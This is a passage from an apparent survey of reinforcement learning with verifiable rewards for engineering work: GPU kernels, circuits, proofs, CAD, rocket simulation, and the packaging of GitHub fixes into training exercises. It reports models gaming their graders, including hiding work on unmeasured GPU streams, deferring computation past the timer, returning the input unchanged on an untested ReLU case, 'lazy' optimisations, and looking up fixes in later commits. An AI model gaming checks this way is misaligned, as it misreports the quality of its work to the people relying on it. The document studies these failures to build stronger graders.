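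More checking would not help much if an agent couldn't fix the errors it found. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agents tested their finished work more than 99% of the time, and about 93% of the errors their tests reported were real. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' own tests, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors that their tests correctly exposed. The repair rate ranged from 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the best, and it correlated almost perfectly with overall accuracy. These agents therefore seem to differ more in their ability to repair a known fault than in their inclination to look for one.

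Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that two attempts with the same pass-or-fail reward can differ greatly in the quality of their debugging. They have the model compare its own attempts, and they add a small bonus to the reward for those with better debugging. The bonus is never large enough for a failed attempt to score higher than a passing one. This improved results for both models they trained.

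### Frontier models in late 2026

The strongest commercial models have largely outgrown the benchmark behind most of these numbers, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because of flawed tests and leaked problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's audit found tests that may reject valid solutions in most of the issues that models often fail, so a gap of a few points between two leading models on this benchmark means very little. The replacements have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Terminal-Bench is already at version 4.0, which removed eight tasks from version 3.0 and fixed 19, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026).

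Another sign of these models' ability is that researchers now use them to check tests. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether each test was fair and wrote alternative fixes to prove when one was not. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the flagged tests without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33. Large-scale and low-level programming is still difficult for models, however. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, finds that even good environments and graders are not enough on the hardest coding tasks. On those tasks, agents exploit the grader, avoid low-level code, or write shortcuts that are fast only for particular inputs.

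Nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of a frontier model's score is due to RLVR, because the laboratories don't publish results for the same model with and without it. The score also depends on the tools the model is given. In the comparison Wei and colleagues compiled, GPT-4o resolves 23.2% of the issues with one set of tools and 38.8% with another. Training also combines several methods. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an unusually open account from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes test-rewarded practice with 64 attempts at each exercise as one stage among several, alongside distillation, in which a model learns from other models' outputs.

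Even if a laboratory published how much of a model's gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from imitation, the split would hold only for the benchmark used. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, reinforcement learning supplied 7.8 points of the model's 11.1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, or about 70%. On SWE-bench Pro, 13.4 of the 17.9 points the same model gained came from imitation.

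## Which other engineering skills have a result that a machine can measure?

A test suite passes or fails a patch, but the result of much other engineering work is a number, such as how fast a program runs or how far from its target a rocket lands. A number can distinguish attempts that a pass/fail test scores equally. Eight correct programs get the same score from a test suite, so comparing their scores gives the model nothing to learn from, but they will seldom run at exactly the same speed. However, measurements can be slow, noisy or wrong. This section covers fast code for graphics processors, digital circuits, programs with machine-checked proofs, and mechanical design.

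### Fast code for graphics processors

A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor, or GPU, which performs thousands of small calculations at once. Most people who build neural networks never write one, because the PyTorch library supplies ready-made kernels for common operations. Few people have the expertise to write better ones. When NVIDIA released a new generation of GPUs, specialists needed two years to produce an efficient version of one important kernel for it.

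Most of the research uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, of which 100 involve a single operation, 100 a short sequence of operations, and 50 a whole neural network. Each task supplies working PyTorch code, and the model has to write kernels that produce the same output in less time. The grader runs both versions on random inputs, compares the outputs within a small tolerance, and times them. The speed-up is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's time, so 2 means twice as fast.

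Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on 180 of these tasks. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed-up, and an incorrect one scored 0. Each attempt consisted of four turns, and before each new turn the model saw how its previous kernel had performed. The reward for a turn included a discounted share of the scores that followed:

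R₁ = S₁ + 0.4 S₂ + 0.16 S₃ + 0.064 S₄

A broken first version could therefore earn credit for leading to a fast third one.

The team tested the model on 100 tasks it had not practised, allowing 16 attempts of eight turns each, or 128 kernels per task. The share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. The average speed-up of the best kernel for each task rose from 0.53 to 1.10, counting unsolved tasks as zero. The average single attempt reached a speed-up of only 0.40, up from 0.08. A version trained without the revision turns solved just as many tasks, but its speed-up was lower, at 0.85, so practice in revising seems to have helped with speed more than with correctness.

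The team also tried giving partial credit for code that compiled or ran, much as CodeRL had. The model learned to write kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. In *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model is given two earlier kernels with their measured speeds, explains why one is faster, and writes a new one. The reported speed-up over all 250 tasks has a mean of 3.12 and a median of 1.42; a few very large gains, up to 120-fold, raise the mean. One 64-fold gain came from a task whose PyTorch code multiplied a full matrix by a diagonal one. Everything off the diagonal is zero, so the multiplication only rescales each row, and the model's code rescaled the rows directly. This is a sound optimisation, but the size of the gain reflects how wasteful the original code was.

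CUDA-L1 was also trained on the tasks it was later tested on, as Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUDA Agent*. Its results show how far the system can improve those 250 programs, which has some practical value, but they are weak evidence that it would do as well on new ones.

Dai's team generated 6,000 training tasks by combining up to five PyTorch operations, and removed those that resembled KernelBench. The team also replaced raw speed-up, which favoured easy kernels, with a four-level reward: −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 for one more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 for one that also beat torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, by the same margin. The starting model, ByteDance's Seed1.6, beat torch.compile on 27.2% of KernelBench tasks. After training, it did so on 96.8%, and its average speed-up over torch.compile (the geometric mean) rose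 from 0.69 to 2.11. Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training, beat torch.compile on 66.4% of the tasks.

A model trained for speed can also produce code that is correct but little faster than the baseline, which a pass mark would not reveal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained models to write kernels in Triton, a simpler GPU language. The share of correct kernels that at least matched PyTorch's speed kept rising during training, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The model had learned to rewrite a trivial operation, such as a sum, and leave the slow parts to PyTorch. Liu's team calls this "lazy optimization" and countered it by rewarding the model for working on the real bottlenecks. On the tasks with short sequences of operations, 31.6% of the kernels from the team's 14-billion-weight model were at least 1.2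 times as fast as PyTorch when the model could revise them over several turns, compared with 28.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### When the stopwatch is wrong

The same kernel takes slightly different times on different runs, and the group comparison amplifies this noise because it divides by the standard deviation. If the timings of eight equally fast kernels happen to differ by 1%, the division produces advantages as large as those from a real difference in speed.

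Li and colleagues dealt with timing noise by running each candidate for 30 minutes on a GPU that nothing else was using, alternating it with the PyTorch version in random order. They rounded the speed-up toward 1, so any kernel within 1% of PyTorch's speed scored exactly 1.00. If a speed-up exceeded 3, they measured it again on a second GPU. At 30 minutes each, the 5.3 million attempts in the R1-Zero run would have taken about 300 years of GPU time. Kevin's training involved only about 20,000 kernels. Kernel researchers can train with so few partly because every correct kernel receives a graded score.

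Timing for longer does not help if the timer measures the wrong thing. *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a reward's error as the sum of random noise and systematic bias. Noise makes each attempt less informative, while bias pushes training in the wrong direction, and more computing pushes the model further that way.

A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but the KernelBench timer used to train CUDA-L1 measured only the main one. In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 kernels put work on other streams, so the timer stopped before the work was done, and the average speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. The team then changed the timer to wait for every stream. Users on GitHub later found another trick, in which the kernel returned an object that looked like a result and did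 the calculation only when the grader checked its value, after the timing had ended.

The comparison can be unfair even when the timing is accurate. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have circuits that multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and one line of code makes PyTorch use them. KernelBench timed PyTorch with this setting off, so a kernel could gain a large speed-up by turning it on. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from a team mostly at Meta, turned the setting on for both PyTorch and the kernels. It also tested the kernels on larger, smaller and negative inputs, because the usual ones all lay between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 had exploited that range in a task called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Since the test had no negative numbers, its kernel could return the input as it was, for a reported 374-fold speed-up.

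Under the stricter rules, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and none of the other six models did better. The setting alone affected 21.2% of the tasks and the new inputs alone affected 11.6%. At a lower precision, where PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5 still reached a speed-up of 1.63 on the tasks with short sequences of operations, and the Meta team doesn't conclude that models can't write fast kernels.

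The Meta team tested general models that had one turn to answer, so its results do not show how much of CUDA Agent's 2.11 would remain under stricter checks. Dai and colleagues prevented the model from editing the grading scripts or calling PyTorch's ready-made functions, and they stopped the timer only after the GPU had finished. But they checked correctness on five random inputs under the standard KernelBench protocol, so that protocol's blind spot may also affect their results.

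*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined six graders of this kind using 716 kernels. Of the kernels that a grader accepted and the audit could classify as sound or faulty, between 51.7% and 66.9% were faulty because they gave wrong outputs, used forbidden library code, or distorted the timing. The collection included specially constructed cases, so these percentages are not the error rate of an ordinary training run. The graders also rejected between 5% and 12% of the kernels that the audit found sound.

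The team used the stricter audit to select one kernel for each of 232 tasks, but the audit approved a kernel for only 62 of them (27%). At most 3.2% of the approved kernels were unsafe, meaning that a separate review found a violation. The ordinary graders selected a kernel for 40% to 90% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of those kernels were unsafe.

Faulty measurement can also hide real gains. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) lists ten measurement errors in 19 experiments. Two of the errors had hidden improvements. In one case, the candidate and the reference had started with different random weights, so their outputs could not match. Running a hand-written kernel known to be good through the whole process exposed four of the ten errors. *UI-Mate* checks its exercises the same way, by requiring the grader to accept a known solution.

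Even an accurate speed-up leaves out much of what an engineer would want to know. KernelBench fixes the size of the inputs, so a kernel may be slower at other sizes. Performance also varies between GPUs. CUDA-L1's kernels, tuned for one model of GPU, had a median speed-up of 1.42 on that model and 1.18 on a cheaper consumer card. In the Meta tests, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch. The benefit to the whole program also depends on how much of its time the program spends in the kernel. If that is 10%, doubling the kernel's speed makes the program only about 5% faster.

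### Digital circuits

Engineers describe digital circuits in text, usually in a language called Verilog. The text looks like a program, but it specifies parts that all operate at once and stored values that change at each tick of a clock.

Engineers can check such a design in three broad ways. The first is simulation, which takes seconds. A program called a testbench feeds inputs to a software copy of the circuit and compares the outputs with the correct ones. The second is synthesis, which converts the text into logic gates, followed by layout, which places and connects them. These steps take minutes to hours and give estimates of the circuit's area, power use and highest clock speed. The third is manufacturing the chip and testing it, which takes months.

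Researchers first trained models on Verilog without running the code. *Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) based its reward on how closely the structure of the model's code matched that of a reference design, partly because training data was scarce. This reward improves on SWE-RL's text comparison by ignoring differences in layout and spelling, but it still gives a low score to a correct circuit with an unusual structure.

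Two projects used simulation instead. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) addressed the shortage of testbenches by generating them automatically. Its model learned first from worked examples that included reasoning, then from reinforcement learning. With 7 billion weights, it matched or surpassed DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general model, on two benchmarks of Verilog problems. *VeriReason* (2025) combined an imitation stage with GRPO, using testbench results as feedback. It reports that the trained models produced up to 2.8 times as many correct designs on the first attempt as the starting models. Its best result was 83.1% on one part of the VerilogEval benchmark, with five tries per problem. That was higher than the score of GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model by then.

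*VERIRL* (2025) replaced the testbench with a reward model. The model can score a circuit that has no testbench, but it only estimates whether the design works.

How much a simulation proves depends on the circuit. A circuit that takes a year as a 12-bit number and signals whether it is a leap year has 4,096 possible inputs. A testbench can try them all, so it will catch a circuit that wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion per second. If a circuit has memory, its output also depends on the order of its inputs. For most circuits, then, a testbench checks only a sample of the possible behaviour, as software tests do.

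A testbench also doesn't measure size, power use or the fastest clock speed at which the circuit would work. Training only on simulation therefore doesn't reward a compact design over a sprawling one if both give the right outputs. Estimates from synthesis and layout could be used to reward compactness, but they take more computation. A training run of Kevin's size, with an hour of layout for each attempt, would need a little over two years of computer time. Many machines working in parallel could do that in days, so the amount of computation is large but not prohibitive.

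### Programs with machine-checked proofs

Tools such as Dafny, Verus and Lean let a programmer prove that a program meets its specification, a logical statement of what the program must do for every permitted input. The programmer writes the specification, the program and enough of a proof for the tool to check that the program meets the specification. For modest programs, the check takes seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer.

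Such a check covers all permitted inputs, including those nobody thought to test. Suppose the specification for the billing library's date function defines the calendar correctly and requires the right number of days between any two dates. Code that uses the faulty four-year rule then has no valid proof, even though it passes a test about 2024. Unless the tool itself has errors, a correctly configured grader of this kind doesn't accept a program that violates its specification.

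Formal verification suits RLVR very well in principle, because the reward can be 1 if the tool accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. The grader must reject proofs that use Lean's "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or Dafny's "assume", which introduces a claim that the tool accepts without proof. Both are useful for work in progress, but a model could use them to skip the difficult part. The grader must also prevent the model from editing the specification. Training is still difficult when the model rarely completes a proof, because an almost complete proof earns the same zero as an empty file.

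The proof shows only that the program matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

Other mistakes are harder to spot. If the date specification wrongly defined every fourth year as a leap year, the tool would accept the faulty program and reject the correct one. A specification can also set conditions that no input satisfies, for example by requiring the start date to be both before and after the end date. Every program then meets the specification, because no permitted input exists that could make it fail.

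This problem gets worse if the model writes the specification as well as the program, because it could write a trivial one, such as that the function returns a whole number. One defence is to test the specification on correct and deliberately broken programs, as Tencent's team does with its graders. But this only shows that the specification correctly accepts or rejects those particular programs. Even though the proof covers every input, the evidence that it proves the right thing still comes from a handful of cases and somebody's judgement.

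A model that practises on specifications written by others gets better at satisfying them. Finding out what a customer needs and noticing what a written requirement leaves out are separate skills, which the proof checker cannot grade.

### Mechanical design

Computer-aided design (CAD) software stores the exact geometry of a part, and many parts can be written as short programs that draw outlines, extend them into solids and cut holes. A language model can write such a program. If there is a target shape, a grader can build the model's part and compare the two. One common measure divides the volume the two shapes share by the total volume they cover:

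match = volume in both shapes / volume in either shape

Identical shapes score 1 and shapes that don't overlap score 0. The calculation is quick, and its partial credit keeps the attempts in a group from all scoring the same.

But a feature's volume is a poor guide to its importance. Consider a plate measuring 100 by 60 by 10 millimetres, with four bolt holes 6 millimetres wide. If the model omits all four holes, it still scores about 98%, though nobody can bolt the plate to anything. A plate that has all its holes but is 5% too thick scores lower, at about 95%. A grader could check the holes separately or test whether a simulated bolt fits through each one, but somebody has to anticipate which features matter.

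The measure also requires the finished shape in advance, so, like imitation, it rewards reproducing a known part. A bracket of a different shape would score badly even if it carried the same load with less metal.

A simulator can instead grade how a design performs. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) used RocketPy, which calculates a model rocket's flight from its motor, dimensions, materials, fins and parachutes. RocketPy has predicted peak altitude to within 2% for several documented flights. Simonds added estimates of stress and cost, and limits that rule out impossible designs, such as a body narrower than its motor.

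One task was to design a rocket that would reach 3,048 metres. Altitude accuracy counted for 50% of the score, cost and a gentle landing for 15% each, and surviving intact and landing near the launch site for 10% each. The second task was to design a rocket that would land as close as possible to a target 5.65 kilometres away, with accuracy counting for 75%. Simonds used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and compared it with larger models and one person with several years of experience in university rocket competitions. All but the trained model used the simulation results to improve their designs over successive tries.

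| Best score | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained language model | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| Human expert | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after training | 80.0 | 95.6 |

The trained model beat the expert on both tasks, but it had far more practice. The expert had ten tries at each task and reached their best altitude score on the fifth. The model needed about 3,000 simulated flights to pass the human scores. That difference matters little if a simulated flight takes little compute, and an engineer who needs one good rocket may be happy with a design found this way.

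Simonds gave the model a standardized description of each problem and reports its scores on the same two tasks it trained for. Those scores do not establish that the model learned general principles of rocket design, because it could also have scored well by gradually settling on a good set of dimensions for one target and one wind. Testing it on an altitude, a wind and a list of motors that it had not practised with would help show which it had done.

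The weights in the reward are also a concern. In the altitude task, a rocket loses 10 points if it breaks up in flight and 1.5 points for each extra $100 it costs, up to $1,000. A fragile rocket can therefore outscore a sturdy one that costs $700 more but is otherwise identical. Simonds chose the weights by judgement to resemble competition scoring, and a more accurate simulator would not correct them.

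The best design in the landing task landed within 12 metres of the target, or about 0.2% of the distance. That margin is much smaller than the simulator's 2% error in altitude, so a real rocket built to this design would probably miss by more. Simonds did not build one, and acknowledges that RocketPy leaves out manufacturing irregularities and some environmental effects.

### The checkers compared

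The table compares the checks by how long they take, what they cost and how closely their results match the quality an engineer cares about.

| Check | Time per measurement | Cost | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel timing | Seconds to 30 minutes | Moderate: a GPU running nothing else | Good for the tested sizes and hardware, if the clock and baseline are fair |
| Circuit simulation | Seconds | Low | Good for the cases tried; omits area, power and top speed |
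| Circuit synthesis and layout | Minutes to hours | Moderate to high | Fair to good: estimates of what simulation omits |
| Manufactured chip | Months | Very high | Highest: the real product |
| Proof checker | Seconds to minutes for modest programs | Low | Near certain for the specification, which may be wrong |
| CAD shape match | Seconds | Low | Poor for function: a missing hole hardly counts |
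| Rocket flight simulation | Short enough for thousands of runs | Low | Fair: altitude within about 2% of several real flights |

The fast checks all came from tools that engineers already used, so RLVR is easiest to apply to the parts of each discipline that already had such tools. Chip designers simulate circuits because a mistake in a manufactured chip causes months of delay, and rocket builders simulate flights because they can't afford to crash many rockets. PyTorch's own kernels provided a correct answer and a time to beat.

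Zhou and colleagues argue that AI progress in a field depends less on data or computing power than on a source of feedback that can be scaled up. They apply this idea to three-dimensional scenes, where game engines already detect colliding objects and unreachable rooms. The engine cannot detect whether a scene has the right mood, so a developer accepts or rejects the result. In their tests on 200 scene-editing tasks, training with both kinds of feedback gave the best score.

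The evidence for this pattern has the same flaw as Wei's evidence from benchmarks. Researchers choose fields where a checker is available, so there are few serious attempts in other fields to compare with. The support is also uneven, because training has produced measured gains for kernels, circuits and rockets, while the case made here for proofs and CAD rests on the properties of their checks.

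Adapting a ready-made checker for training also takes more work than it first appears. KernelBench's timer was adequate for engineers who wanted a faster kernel, since they had no reason to hide work from it on a second stream. But training reinforces any trick that lowers the measured time, so CUDA-L1 had to rebuild the timer. Similarly, Simonds had to add rules against impossible rockets that no human builder would have proposed.

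## Why can some software not be packaged as a repeatable exercise?

Every check described so far requires software that already runs. Before a test can grade an attempt at the leap-year bug, somebody has to get the billing library running as it was on the day of the bug report, on a machine its maintainers have never seen, and be able to restart it from exactly that state as often as training requires. Developers have published tens of millions of code changes, yet two of the largest efforts to reuse them turned only one in 920 and one in 41 into exercises. Some changes were lost because nobody could reproduce the software, but many more were lost because records were missing or the set-up work didn't seem worth doing.

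### From an old bug fix to an exercise

Suppose the maintainer fixed the leap-year bug in 2024. The fix is still in the project's history as a pull request that mentions the bug report, stored on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automatically converts such records from Python projects into exercises, and later systems follow similar steps.

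A program first selects accepted pull requests that resolve a reported issue and change both the code and the tests. It needs the issue for the instruction and the tests for the grader. The program then splits each change, using the edits to test files for the grader and the remaining edits as the known solution.

Next, the program retrieves the code as it was just before the fix and installs the required packages in a container, a sealed bundle of files and settings that behaves much the same on any machine. Most attempts at packaging fail during this installation. The billing library may require "version 2 or later" of some date package, and the latest version today may behave differently from the latest version in 2024. In SWE-rebench, a language model read each project's installation notes, wrote up to three lists of installation commands, and revised them when they failed. At least one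 list worked in 31% of the projects. After a success, the team recorded the exact version of every package so that others could rebuild the same container.

The tests then run twice, once on the old code and once with the maintainer's fix applied. At least one test must switch from failing to passing, and the tests that already passed must still pass. These checks apply the first section's condition that a grader should reject the start state and accept a known solution.

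But a test can fail on the old code for the wrong reason. If the maintainer's fix added a function called exact_days and the new test calls it, the test can't start without that function. A model that fixes the bug without using that name will fail the test. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) call these cases "error2pass" in *SWE-Factory* and recommend removing them. Their automatic check accepted every valid exercise in a hand-labelled set, but 8% of the exercises it accepted were error2pass cases.

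The last step screens out tests that give different results on the same code. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) ran every candidate three times and kept those whose results never changed. Three runs will usually miss a test that fails only occasionally. A test that fails at random once in twenty runs has an 86% chance of passing all three, but only an 8% chance of passing the 50 runs that Golubev and colleagues used to select exercises for their agent.

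Containers can also crash during training, which makes a good attempt look like a failure. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, the model's developers record why each attempt failed and exclude those in which the environment crashed. If more than half of the attempts in a group remain, they repeat valid ones to fill the gaps. Otherwise, they drop the whole group.

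### One pipeline from start to finish

SWE-rebench V2 extended the method to 20 programming languages, and its team published how many changes survived each stage.

| Stage | Changes left | Share of previous stage | Projects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 29,511,758 | | 145,306 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
| In a project worth setting up | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
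| Runs, and a test switches from fail to pass | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

The first two cuts remove 97% of the changes before anyone tries to run the code. These changes may run, but their developers didn't write a test or didn't link the change to a written problem. The team recovered some of them by having a language model write the problem statement from the pull request, which added over 120,000 exercises in projects it had already set up. But a description of a fix can easily give the fix away. In a sample of 509 such statements, 23% leaked some detail of the solution and 2.4% revealed it outright. The CodeMidas exercises don't need a bug report.

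Of the changes the team tried to run, 93% failed at set-up. An AI agent tried once to set up each project, using its most recent candidate change, and the team reused the resulting recipe for that project's older changes. This worked for about a fifth of the projects. Common causes of failure included the wrong version of a compiler or other tool, a missing system library, and the agent stopping when the set-up looked complete but wasn't. Some projects needed a password or a private collection of packages.

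A side experiment indicates how many of these failures were due to the agent rather than the software. The team took 103 tasks from different projects for which people had already written working set-up instructions. In the best configuration, the agent matched 27% of those set-ups in one try and 63% in ten. Retrying would have been cheap, since a try cost about nine cents and the whole set-up stage cost about $1,900 in model fees, but the team used a single try to get the most exercises for its effort. Building containers for all the candidates was the larger job and took about 26,400 hours of machine time.

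### Why the yields differ so much

Reported yields from other pipelines range from 8% to 76%. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenSWE, a collection of Python exercises built using agents on 64 machines for about two weeks. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University, processed about a million changes in many languages. *RepoForge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), mostly from Huawei, built 7,304 exercises without manual work.

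| Pipeline | Changes it tried to package | Working exercises | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues | 153,400 | 21,336 | 14% |
| SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues | 583,809 | 32,079 | 5% |
| SWE-Factory, Guo and colleagues | 671 | 269 | 40% |
| OpenSWE, Fu and colleagues | 572,114 | 45,320 | 8% |
| SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues | About 1 million | 717,122 | 76% (as reported) |
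| RepoForge, Chen and colleagues | Not reported | 7,304 | Unknown |
| *GLM-5* | Not reported | Over 10,000 | Unknown |

These percentages measure different things. SWE-Factory's 671 issues came from only 12 projects, so a successful setup for one issue could serve as a starting point for the next. Its exercises cost about 4.5 cents each.

The gap between 7% and SWE-Universe's 76% at the set-up stage is mostly due to differences in effort and strictness. SWE-Universe's agent worked on each change separately, for up to 100 turns, and could switch the code between its faulty and repaired states to test its own work. The Qwen team had also trained the agent's model on successful set-ups. SWE-Universe's requirement was also looser. The agent only had to supply a script that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and it could write its own test if the project's tests were awkward to run,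 whereas SWE-rebench V2 ran each project's full test suite.

The looser requirement is also easy to cheat. For the leap-year bug, an agent could write a script that searches the file for the text of the maintainer's fix. The script would reject the old code and accept the new without running either. It would also reject a correct repair that calls the date library. The Qwen team has a model inspect every script for such tricks while the agent is still working, so that the agent can try again. On a benchmark of 320 changes, Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to succeed on 85%, but only 78% passed the inspection. The team's own model did better overall, but succeeded on 58% of changes in C and C++, compared with 85% in Python.

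A packaged exercise may stop working. When Fu's team ran the 21,300 finished SWE-rebench exercises on its own machines, the human-written fix no longer worked in about 2,500 of them, even though the original team had recorded the package versions.

Some exercises that work are still not useful for training. Fu and colleagues had a model attempt each of their 45,320 exercises four times and kept the roughly 9,000 that it solved once or twice. Building all the exercises cost $891,000, or about $20 each, and the attempts and selection cost another $576,000, for a total of about $160 per exercise kept. The discarded exercises were too easy or too hard for that model, so another team might still use them.

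### What resists packaging

An obstacle to packaging software is expensive, but not impossible, to overcome if someone with enough money and access could rebuild the missing piece and check the copy against the original. Packaging is impossible when the original is gone and nobody recorded it, or when using it once changes it permanently. The table sorts obstacles into these two groups, with examples from a company that runs its own billing system.

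| Obstacle | Example | What money can buy | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanished or unpinned dependencies | The code accepts any recent version of a date package | A search for the versions in use at the time, or a rewritten substitute | The exact behaviour of a package that nobody kept |
| Outside services and credentials | Charging a card through a payment company | A simulated payment service | Quirks of the real service that the simulation's builders never noticed |
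| Special hardware | Software for a card reader | The device, or a program that imitates it | Devices that no longer exist and that nobody documented |
| Private data | A crash caused by one customer's old invoices | Invented invoices, or the owner's permission | The real records, for anyone without permission |
| Live users | Whether customers understand a new bill | Simulated customers, or paid testers | The same person's first reaction a second time |
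| Time and load | Two payments that arrive at the same instant | A fake clock, artificial traffic, control over the order of events | Rare combinations that nobody recorded |
| Colleagues' knowledge | Why one client's bills round half a cent down | Interviews, written into the instruction | Reasons that everyone has forgotten |

Dependencies cause trouble even when all of a project's packages still exist, because the project's own list of them is often incomplete. *PIPer* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) examined the set-up scripts that GPT-4o wrote for 40 Python projects. In 25% of the projects, the model failed to install packages that the code used but the configuration files didn't list, and in 7.5% it failed to resolve conflicting version requirements. These problems are tedious to solve, but an agent can usually use the code and the error messages to work out what is missing.

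Private data is a barrier only to outsiders. The billing company can copy its own invoices into a container and train on last year's incidents, but a university can't. Companies with users therefore have a supply of exercises that public researchers lack.

The screen for unstable tests keeps noise out of the reward, but it probably also removes exercises on bugs that depend on timing, which are common and difficult. If two payments collide only sometimes, for example, a test for the collision will fail on some runs and pass on others. An engineer could save the exercise by controlling the order of events so that the collision happens every time, but a pipeline built for half a million changes doesn't do that work for each case. Bugs that involve several machines are even harder to package. SWE-rebench V2 covers only projects that fit in a single container, and lists as a limitation that this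 leaves out systems with separate databases, message queues or other services.

The filter for clear issue text similarly screens out work that depends on colleagues, because it removes issues that a stranger couldn't resolve from the text alone. This is reasonable for training, since the agent has no one to ask. Some of these exercises still get through, and models rarely solve them. V2 compared clean exercises with flagged ones, where, for example, the tests expected a function name that the issue never mentioned or the issue relied on an outside web page. Given three tries, five models solved 26% to 34% of the clean exercises and 4% to 8% of the flagged ones. Adding the missing fact to the instruction can repair the exercise, as it did in the SWE-Gym audit, but the model then gets no practice in finding out whom to ask.

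### What a replica costs

Companies now sell copies of outside services and commercial products for models to train on when the originals are the obstacle. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training environments for a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development.

A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack at around $300,000. Single tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, though software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so spreading the $300,000 copy over 300 tasks would add $1,000 to the price of each. OpenSWE's $20 environments are far cheaper because public code comes with its own tests and a known solution.

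Many of the cheap copies are bad. One laboratory researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders let a language model write the copy and barely check it. A bug in the copy can corrupt the reward. For example, if the copy's date filter does nothing, an attempt that uses the filter correctly will get the wrong answer, and training will discourage the model from using date filters. The computing wasted on a bad task can cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, twelve times the price of a $200 task.

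Buyers also want evidence that a task is possible. Several interviewees mentioned a minimum pass rate of 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with a 2% pass rate yields at least one success in 64 attempts about 73% of the time, which is consistent with the calculation for silent groups. If the model never passes, nobody can tell whether the task is hard or impossible unless another person solves it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

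Interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. Experts are fairly easy to hire, but somebody has to check their work, including whether a language model wrote it. Graders need many rounds of repair because models find ways to cheat, such as looking up the fix in later changes in the project's history. A careful builder therefore has to delete those changes from the container. The start-up founders have a commercial reason to stress how hard quality control is, but researchers on the buying side made the same complaint.

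Even a careful copy includes only the behaviour that its builders knew about. The companies that make the original products know more of the unusual cases, so they are natural partners for this work. Some laboratories have begun to work with them, but Barber and Denain couldn't establish how much these partnerships involve building environments.

### Training a model to do the set-up

Set-up is itself an engineering skill, so if it is the bottleneck, RLVR might train models to do it. PIPer attempts this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model reads part of a project and writes one installation script, without seeing any results along the way. The script passes if it runs without an error and the code can then find all the packages it imports.

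Running hundreds of untested scripts in separate containers was more than the team wanted to manage during training, so it had another model, GPT-4.1, read each script and predict the results of the check:

R = −1 if there is no script; 0 if the script would fail; otherwise 1 − (unresolved imports / 100), but never below 0

A script that works but leaves 20 imports unresolved scores 0.8. The reward is a prediction of an automatic check's result, so it can be wrong in ways the check would not be.

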